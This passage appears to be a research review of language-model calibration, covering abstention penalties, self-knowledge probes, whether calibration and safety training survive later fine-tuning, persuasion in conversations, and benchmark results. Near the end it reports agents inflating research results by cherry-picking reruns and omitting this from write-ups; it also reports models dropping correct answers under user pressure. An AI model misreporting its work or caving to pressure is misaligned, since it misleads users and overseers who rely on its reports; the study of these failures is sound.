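| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | about 0% | 54 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 69 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 55 |

Penalizing wrong answers can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, but too large a penalty makes it abstain on many questions it could answer correctly. A mild penalty removed almost half the errors and lost about one right answer in a hundred. The heavy penalty removed three-quarters of the errors but lost about 26 right answers in every hundred questions, so by this score the model did no better than the one that never abstained. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

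In the same experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with a penalty that varied and was stated in the prompt. The model abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for a single penalty. This is a difficulty for Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that one model may be best at every threshold, provided the instructions state it. Better training may solve this, but for now developers have no proven way to get good scores at every threshold from one model.

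### Reporting calibration beside accuracy

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense proposed keeping benchmark scoring as it is and publishing a calibration score next to every result. Leaderboards would add a column for it, and paper reviewers would treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in method, much like missing training settings. Most benchmarks already judge each answer right or wrong, so evaluators would only need to also record the model's confidence in each answer. They reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 but did not continue to do so for later models.

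They consider their proposal compatible with penalties for errors, and the two do complement each other. A calibration score can distinguish 76% from 99% confidence, which a threshold misses. The penalty changes the headline number that developers compete on, while a separate calibration column affects training only if buyers and reviewers care about it. The column would need more than ECE, since a model can score well on ECE with uninformative confidence reports, and evaluators would need a standard prompt to make results comparable. For essays or advice, where many different answers are acceptable, researchers have not agreed on what counts as correct or what the confidence refers to. Calibration rewards based on checked answers have the same limitation, so a large part of ordinary chatbot use is left to raters' judgement.

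### Preference data that would settle the point

The studies of raters do not separate a dislike of doubt from a dislike of wrong answers. To separate them, researchers could collect a model's right and wrong answers to questions with known answers, and write each one both with and without a hedge, changing nothing else. Raters would score all four combinations, which would directly measure $a$ and $b$ in the condition for hedging. Half the raters would see the correct answer and half would not. If only the informed raters scored hedged errors higher than plain ones, helping raters check facts would fix the problem. If both groups marked hedged answers down, the raters would dislike hedging itself, and better fact-checking would not help.

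Researchers could then use the same answers to test whether preference data cause the overconfidence of trained models. In one training set, the preferred version would be plain when the answer is right and hedged when it is wrong, so that hedges match accuracy. In the other, the preferred version would be the one the raters chose. Researchers would train the same SFT model on each set, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and test it on new questions. If the model's hedges followed its accuracy after training on the matched set but disappeared after training on the raters' choices, those choices would be the cause. If the hedges disappeared with both sets, the cause would more likely be the optimisation or habits the model had before.

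## Whether the correction carries over to new questions and lasts

When a training method improves a model's stated confidence, the improvement may extend to every kind of question or only to those like the training set. With RLCR, calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training and averaged 0.21 on other tests. Training may also suppress overconfidence without removing it, in which case later training on something else could bring it back. The available evidence on whether corrections last comes mostly from behaviours other than confidence.

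### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy and then studied what the models had learned. Most of the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they included base and instruction-tuned versions. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), MedMCQA (medical questions) and arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets with MedMCQA. The researchers used each topic for either training or testing, but not both, so a model might train on biology and law and then be tested on philosophy.

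Each model received a question with its options and had to estimate its chance of being right before answering. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters and a linear probe, which turns a model's internal activity into a single number, to predict the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning. The adapted network could no longer answer questions and served only to estimate the original model's chance of being right.

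Before training, the models' written percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and every model had improved on every dataset. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of written percentages.

The researchers then compared the estimates with the consistency of each model's answers. If a model gives probability $p_j$ to option $j$ out of $M$, its output consistency is

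$$1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

This is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether that option is right or wrong.

On the medical test topics, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On four-option arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The other models mostly followed the same pattern. They had learned to predict accuracy on arithmetic, but on MMLU-Pro and medicine their estimates were closer to a measure of how consistently they answered.

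The likely reason is that the arithmetic test closely resembled the training data. The test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set contained harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. It contained nothing as similar to philosophy or ophthalmology. Yax and colleagues found that the arithmetic-trained models' estimates also tracked consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro. Estimates from models trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro tracked consistency on all five datasets.

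The same held for individual questions. The researchers measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar the question, the more the estimate tracked consistency instead of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains only part of the pattern. The estimate also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model work. Someone who has seen a model fail at long multiplication can predict that it will fail at it again, but has learned nothing about its knowledge of eye diseases. A model can use consistency on any question, which would explain why that part carries over.

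### Why consistent errors go unnoticed

Suppose a model answers three questions with four options each, and spreads whatever probability is left evenly over the other three options.

| Question | Favourite answer | Probability of favourite | Probability of right answer | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa (right) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
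| Capital of Kazakhstan | Astana (right) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

A confidence estimate based on how consistently the model answers will be equally high for Ottawa and Sydney and low for Astana. It detects hesitation, but it can't distinguish a firmly held mistake, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, from firmly held knowledge. Training on the Australian question might teach the model that it gets that question wrong, but this wouldn't help with the next false belief on another subject.

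On the medical test, the trained Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never put its chance of being right below 25%, the level of random guessing. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because training text contains false claims and a model may be as confident in them as in true ones.

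How much this harms calibration depends on how often the model's highly consistent answers are wrong. If 90% of them are right on the training topics, the model can learn to report 0.9 confidence for them and be well calibrated. On a new topic where only 60% are right, 0.9 is 30 percentage points too high. *The Alignment Paradox* found that instruction-tuned models often repeat the same false answer, so they may be especially prone to this error.

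A better training target can lower a model's overall confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1-mini learned to state how consistent its answers were, its stated confidence was still too high. The overconfidence shrank when the researchers instead trained it to state the accuracy they had observed at each level of consistency. But this target would still assign the same confidence to Ottawa as the capital of Canada and Sydney as the capital of Australia if the model gave both answers equally consistently.

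These results may understate what calibration rewards can achieve. The models in the main experiment judged multiple-choice questions before answering and without writing out any reasoning, whereas an RLCR model reasons and answers first. Comparing accuracy with consistency on an RLCR model would show whether the reasoning helps it notice mistakes it makes consistently on unfamiliar topics, but nobody has done this.

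### Confidence when the model's knowledge changes

A model's knowledge can also change while the questions stay the same, because developers keep training it. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a confidence estimator trained on early versions of a model still works on later ones. They used checkpoints (saved versions) from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For the Olmo models, they trained the estimator on checkpoints from 10% to 30% of the way through pretraining and tested it on checkpoints from 40% to the end.

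Ordinary scores would hide a failure, because most checkpoints know the common facts and miss the obscure ones. An estimator that had only learned which questions are hard would do well on all of them. The researchers therefore built contrast sets of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. If the estimator gives the two checkpoints confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$, and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the first is

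$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

provided the two outcomes are otherwise independent. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.27. An estimator that judges only the question gives both checkpoints 0.5 and does no better than chance.

For Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, the model's own consistency had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, almost equal to the 0.890 of an "oracle" estimator trained directly on the later checkpoints. On the contrast set, consistency scored 0.760 and the oracle scored 0.825. Later checkpoints are usually the ones that are right, so even the oracle's score needs to be compared with a baseline. On TriviaQA, a rule that ignored the question and trusted later versions of Marin more scored 0.783 on the contrast set.

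Training the estimator on several checkpoints at once improved its performance on the contrast sets. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues think this is because many rules fit a single checkpoint equally well, and only some of them use signs that the model knows the answer. A developer who corrects confidence once and then keeps teaching the model new facts can't assume the corrected confidence will reflect what the model has since learned.

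### The claim that models spring back

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning is easily undone because language models are elastic. They say that a pretrained model resists changes to its original behaviour, and that a fine-tuned model moves back towards that behaviour when further training disturbs it.

Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives a text probability $p$, the text can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lowering the prediction loss is therefore the same as compressing the data better. If a model with limited capacity has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves the most space by fitting the huge one well.

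Ji and colleagues then add a little new data and calculate how the fit to each of the old datasets changes. If the sizes of the large and small datasets are $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$, the fit to the small one worsens faster by a factor of the order of

$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. For Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data, $k$ would be about 130.

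The theorem describes a model trained on all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually leaves out the original text, so that text can't directly pull the model back. The theorem makes the prediction plausible, but the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

To test resistance, the researchers saved three versions of a model during a single round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (inverse). The training loss was lower for inverse training in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. For one pair of Llama 2 7B versions trained on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 for inverse training and 0.202 for forward training.

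Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If the earlier versions wrote less varied answers, inverse training would have a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to return to its earlier behavior.

The test for rebound is closer to what a developer would worry about. Ji and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe replies or positive film reviews. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the desired training started out better, but declined faster and ended up worse than those given less. The decline levelled off after an initial drop, which was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

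None of these experiments measured confidence. Base models write percentages that are far too high, although their answer probabilities are fairly well calibrated. If confidence is elastic too, a return to pretrained behaviour would undo a correction to stated confidence, but it might repair answer probabilities that post-training had sharpened. The cross-tuning experiment on cognitive biases also suggests that pretraining has a lasting influence, because the base model affected the biases more than the instruction data did, but it didn't measure confidence either.

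### Traces that remain after behaviour has reverted

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound test with newer base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They also found that training on the opposite behaviour quickly returned a model to its starting level. But the amount of earlier training did not affect how quickly this happened, whereas Ji and colleagues had found that more heavily trained models fell faster. Models that had learned to give harmful replies on a wide range of subjects also reverted, and mostly stopped giving them after a few steps of training on harmless data.

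Their explanation depends less on the size of the pretraining data and more on how narrow the learned behaviour is. They derive a formula in which the new data push the model one way while its current habits create a rebound. In the simplest case, the rebound is

$$-\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde\pi^{-}_i)^2$$

Here $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the model's reply will show the desired behaviour, $\pi^{-}$ is the probability that it won't, and $\tilde\pi^{+}_i$ and $\tilde\pi^{-}_i$ are the probabilities that the next token is $i$ in each kind of reply. If every desired reply starts with the same token, the first sum is 1 there. If four first tokens are equally common, the sum is 0.25 and the rebound is weaker.

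Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed template to a wide mixture of styles. When they trained the models a second time, those that had learned from the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the new training data was ordinary instructions with no unsafe content. If calibration training works the same way, a model that has learned one stock phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" should stop expressing doubt sooner than a model that has learned many ways to express it.

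They also found that earlier training can still affect a model after its behaviour has been reversed. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it until the score was close to where it had begun, and then taught it again. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned, although all restarted from about the same score. This held for safety, harmful behaviour, and positive and negative film reviews.

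If later fine-tuning overwrites a calibration correction, such traces may allow a little retraining to restore it. But overconfidence that a developer has trained away may also leave traces, and a little careless fine-tuning could then bring it back. In the experiments, harmful behaviour that had disappeared returned after a few steps of training on the wrong data. All of this training was supervised, so the results may not hold for habits that reinforcement learning creates or removes.

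Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the individual training examples that weaken a model's safety training. For each example in Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers, they calculated how strongly it would change the model's parameters (the size of its gradient). They then fine-tuned copies of two instruction-tuned models on 3,000 examples each, using those with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, or a random selection. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful replies succeeded afterwards.

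| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Examples with large gradients also left the models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained version, as elasticity predicts. The shift was moderate. For Qwen, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 with the largest gradients and 0.18 with medium ones. The researchers found a modest tendency for large gradients to point back towards the pretrained parameters in the last layer, and none in the middle layers.

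Many of the damaging examples were short-answer tasks, where the target answer was only a few words and the model would normally have written much more. Such answers rarely express doubt, so fine-tuning a chatbot on bare factual answers may teach it to stop expressing doubt. Bach and colleagues did not test for this effect. They tested only safety, truthfulness and task performance.

### Style and knowledge

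The superficial alignment hypothesis is a more general reason to expect shallow corrections. The 2023 paper *LIMA* introduced it, and Huang, Chen and Dong summarise it as the claim that alignment mainly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core capabilities alone. If it is right, post-training can easily teach a model to hedge, because hedging is a matter of style.

Hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong is harder than hedging more often. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 70 right and hedge 30 answers. One hedges the 30 wrong answers. The other hedges at random, so on average it hedges 21 right answers and states 21 wrong ones plainly. The two models sound equally cautious, but only the first one's hedges help users identify wrong answers.

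The hypothesis could still allow for good calibration if the base model already has the information and post-training only needs to connect it to the wording. Consistency fits this description, because Yax and colleagues found that models learn to report it early in training and can then do so on any subject. Accuracy tracking fits less well, because the models learned it slowly and only for questions close to those they had practised on. A light round of post-training might therefore teach a model to say when its answers are inconsistent, but learning which of its consistent answers are wrong would take evidence from each subject.

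### Tests of later fine-tuning

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing durability directly. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that can see extra material, such as the correct solution. The copy's confidence is justified because it has the solution, but the model that users get learns the same confidence without seeing the solution.

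The CaOPD method replaces the model's confidence statement with the share of its own attempts that were right, and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence was 48 points above its accuracy after one version of ordinary distillation and 12 points below it with CaOPD. When training moved from tool use to science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 with ordinary distillation and 0.126 with CaOPD. The calibration targets seem to have stayed in place during the second stage, so this result shows that continued calibration training keeps working when the subject changes, but not what happens when that training stops.

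Other experiments removed or damaged caution that a model already had. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, which made it much less likely to admit that a question had no answer. Training it on examples of such admissions for only 60 steps restored most of its earlier tendency to make them.

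A simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activity could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had suppressed the expression of ignorance but left the underlying awareness intact. This is the best evidence that caution that seems lost may only be suppressed. However, recognising that a question has no answer is different from recognising that one's own answer is wrong.

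Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested Tülu after successive stages of training on questions that a model should decline to answer. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and checkable instructions, made the model less likely to decline.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence directly, testing Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA after teaching it facts about 200 invented authors. The model's Brier score worsened by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale, and its accuracy fell by 13.9 points. If its stated confidence had stayed near certainty while its accuracy fell, the Brier score would have worsened by about the same amount, so its confidence may not have risen.

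The researchers' own method makes smaller updates on text that the model predicts poorly. With it, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score still worsened by 9.1, which new mistakes alone can't easily explain. The fine-tuning had apparently also weakened the match between confidence and correctness. However, the model had never had calibration training, so the experiment didn't test whether fine-tuning undoes a correction.

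Confidence scores seem fragile under fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that their quality could change considerably between passes through the training data. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning can make uncertainty estimates unreliable before accuracy declines. The paper attributes this to thresholds that no longer fit the updated model, which are easier to fix than a real loss of ability.

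### Long conversations and user pressure

A correction might also fail without further training if a user argues with the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked instruction-tuned models factual questions and replied to the answers with persuasive messages. The models often gave up right answers for wrong ones. In 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

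| Source of the confidence | ECE, first answer | ECE, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.064 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| Added network, trained on all turns together | 0.066 | 0.213 |
| Added network, trained to match accuracy at each turn | 0.050 | 0.023 |

The two added networks are small programs that read the language model's internal activity and produce a confidence. The one trained on all turns together had an ECE of only 0.084 over the whole set of conversations, but that average didn't show how badly it did under pressure. The other network stayed calibrated because its training treated each turn separately. The information needed for good confidence was evidently still present after persuasion, even though the model's own statements didn't reflect it. A network of this second kind trained on TriviaQA also worked well on two other sets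 of factual questions.

In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence changed mainly with the length of the conversation and hardly responded to evidence. Neither this model nor the ones that Zhang, Li and colleagues pressed to change their answers had calibration training. It is still unknown whether RLCR or a similar method makes stated confidence more stable under pressure.

### The missing experiment

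No published experiment appears to test whether a language model trained to state calibrated confidence stays calibrated through later, ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers could train one copy of an instruction-tuned model with RLCR and another with RLVR, on the same questions and for the same number of steps. They would then fine-tune separate copies of each resulting model on data that never mention confidence, one on bare factual answers, one on ordinary conversations, and one with more RLVR on mathematics.

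At regular checkpoints, researchers would measure accuracy, ECE and AUROC on questions similar to the calibration training and on unfamiliar ones. They would also have each version rate its confidence in the same fixed set of answers, to avoid confusing new mistakes with new overconfidence. They would use persuasive conversations to test how user pressure affects the model's confidence. They could also train an extra branch with a small share of calibration examples mixed into the later data, to find out how much continued calibration training is needed to maintain the correction.

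The researchers would test whether the old habit of overconfidence was gone by trying to bring it back. They would train the RLCR copy on a few examples that give 95% confidence for every answer, and count the training steps until it does the same on new questions. For comparison, they would train another copy to give a different number every time, one that the model rarely wrote before RLCR but now writes about as often as 95%. If the first copy learned much faster, traces of the old habit had remained. The researchers could also check whether RLCR had changed the components that raise stated confidence or only counteracted them.

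If ECE rose while AUROC held steady, developers could fix the model's confidence scores with a simple correction fitted to new data, but if AUROC fell too, they would have to retrain the model.

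## How well calibrated released models are in 2026

Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their commercial models, so outsiders can usually test only the final version. On the best-known public test, calibration error has roughly halved since early 2025. Most of that drop probably comes from models getting more questions right.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. Models are prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, so the test measures stated confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE).

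A model's average confidence therefore can't exceed its accuracy plus its RMS error. The table uses this limit to compare three models from the 2025 paper with later models from the same developers on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which listed all three by May 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (early 2025) | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
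| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (early 2025) | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| o1 (early 2025) | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |

Google's calibration error fell by 37 points while its accuracy rose by 42, so higher accuracy alone could explain the fall. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the error fell by 5 and 9 points more than accuracy rose, so their models' confidence may also have fallen modestly. The leaderboard's top entry in August 2025 had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points, so its average confidence was at most 75%. The top entry in December 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points, so its average confidence was at most 94%.

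A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows why the error alone can't tell us whether a model has become better at recognising its limits.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 90% on everything | 80 | 0.50 |
| Knows more | 50 | 90% on everything | 40 | 0.50 |
| Sounds less sure | 10 | 50% on everything | 40 | 0.50 |
| Knows more and knows its limits | 50 | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 10% on the other 50 (5 right) | 0 | 0.90 |

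The second and third models both have half the calibration error of the original, one because it learned more facts and the other because it states lower confidence. Neither is better than the original at identifying its own mistakes.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration error on the leaderboard. An entry just above Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same accuracy, 46.5%, but an RMS error of only 20, compared with Gemini's 51. Its average confidence was therefore at most 67%. If Gemini was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was at least 72%, because the average gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the square of the RMS error (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Accuracy doesn't account for this difference in reported confidence. But the leaderboard doesn't give AUROC, so the better-calibrated model could have written 67% after every answer and received the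 same two scores.

### How the exam inflates the error

HLE's organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, the models failed about 13,000, which went on to human review. This selection makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a model that gets 57 of every 70 proposed questions right and states 81% confidence each time is calibrated on the proposals. If only the questions it missed are kept, its accuracy drops to zero and its calibration error becomes 81 percentage points. A model that could tell the hard questions from the easy ones would have a smaller error, so the early scores reveal a weakness, but they exaggerate how overconfident those models were on ordinary questions. Newer models played no part in the selection, so the bias should be weaker for them, which may explain some of the apparent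 progress.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that gives the right answer with high confidence is marked wrong and counted as overconfident. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 questions correctly with 100% confidence would appear about 16 percentage points overconfident.

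*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect of faulty questions by repairing them and testing Gemini 3 Pro on both versions. On the full set, the model's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the repaired questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases accuracy and error add up to nearly the same total before and after, as they would if the marking had changed but the model's confidence had not. Correcting the exam thus reduced calibration error on the full set by seven points, which would look like progress if it appeared between two model releases. In September 2026 the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition that also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores will not be directly comparable with the old ones either.

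Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error on HLE doesn't measure how often a model invents things. A model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has an error of 0 if all its answers are wrong and 100 if they are all correct.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

The Omniscience index, from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures more directly whether models make up answers. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

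When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro was first with 13, ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 on its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The company had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 67 probably understates the gain.

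Again, most of the gain can come from knowledge. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so with a score of 67 it must have answered about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. If it had answered those too and got them all wrong, it would still have scored 58, so holding back added about nine points.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, the best-scoring model, the rounded scores imply a rate of about 12/21, or 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, had a rate of 4%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

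A model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer, and one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the board at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Accuracy and hallucination rate therefore have to be considered together, and the ranking they produce depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong answer. A hypothetical model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would give 1.6 wrong answers per hundred questions and score 58, well below Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the hypothetical model would score 55 and Fable 5.2 about 43.

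Training on the public questions doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. But the index tests abstention only on answerable questions. AbstentionBench, on which Tülu declined less often after reinforcement learning, also includes questions that nobody should answer as asked, such as those with false premises. A model could do well on Omniscience and still answer such questions as asked.

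### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models compared

Leaderboards mostly cover finished models, but *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of open-weight models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google. The study collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly in science and mathematics.

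The first experiment repeated OpenAI's GPT-4 measurement on many more models, using the probabilities they gave to the answer letters on four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and the much harder GPQA. Instruction-tuned models from most families, but not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter in each question and had higher expected calibration error (ECE) than their base versions.

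Calibration in the reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and ended up nearly certain of it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at greater length and were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Yaldiz and colleagues, however, found that smaller Qwen3 models were nearly always certain of their choice after reasoning. The two groups used different questions and prompts, so whether Qwen3 is overconfident may depend on the test.

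Müller and colleagues argue that once probabilities have collapsed in this way, no later correction can recover the lost information. Their main results don't support a claim that strong. If answers given a probability of 0.9999 are right more often than answers given 0.99, a temperature adjustment can still separate the two. AUROC would show whether they are, but Müller and colleagues chose not to use it as a criterion.

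The second experiment tested long answers, averaging from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA. It left out the base models, which could not follow the task well enough. The researchers drew ten responses to each prompt and applied four measures of confidence to the same responses:

| Measure | Result on long answers |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few high values; no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models |
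| Probability of calling its own answer true | Close to 1 for many models, right or wrong |
| Product of confidences in individual tokens | Close to 0 for nearly everything |
| Agreement among the ten responses | Higher agreement went with higher accuracy |

The third measure fails because multiplying the confidences of many tokens gives a tiny number even if every step is correct. For 1,000 tokens at 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004. On the hardest questions, stated confidence was slightly more useful in the gpt-oss models, although their letter probabilities had collapsed, so a model can evidently lose one kind of confidence signal and keep some of the other.

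The good result for agreement is harder to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' earlier finding that many instruction-tuned models were overconfident by this measure. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues summarise each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. A model that is right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time when its confidence is 90%, 80% and 70% would have a correlation of 1, despite being overconfident by 30 percentage points. Their calibration plots do compare the levels, and they describe the plots for agreement as well aligned. But on the multiple-choice sets, the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. Three of the four options were wrong, and when a model consistently rejects an obviously wrong option, its high agreement counts as justified confidence.

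A released model can state well-calibrated probabilities on the right task. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) compared two frontier models' probability estimates with human labels for 2,465 items drawn from police reports of road crashes. One model had a calibration error of 0.003. The other had an error roughly ten times as large and overestimated how often the events in question had occurred. Both models did the same task and were scored the same way, so the difference must come from the models or from how they responded to the prompt.

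### Overstated results in long tasks

By 2026 many people use models as agents that work for hours and then report what they did. Users don't usually ask these agents for a confidence percentage, and they have to judge from the report whether the work is finished.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their techniques with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. In their write-ups, both models inflated their results and presented existing ideas as more original than they were.

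The scores were inflated mainly because the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best one. If a useless method is run ten times and chance moves each result by about one point, the best run will score about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Yet both models wrote in their transcripts that the practice would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

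These models had the right information but left it out of the report, whereas an overconfident model misjudges its own success. A calibration reward would not obviously help, because it scores the model's stated confidence and not whether its write-up is complete. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its system card (the safety report published with a model) that Sol sometimes cheats. Developers disclose less about calibration. None of the recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included it.

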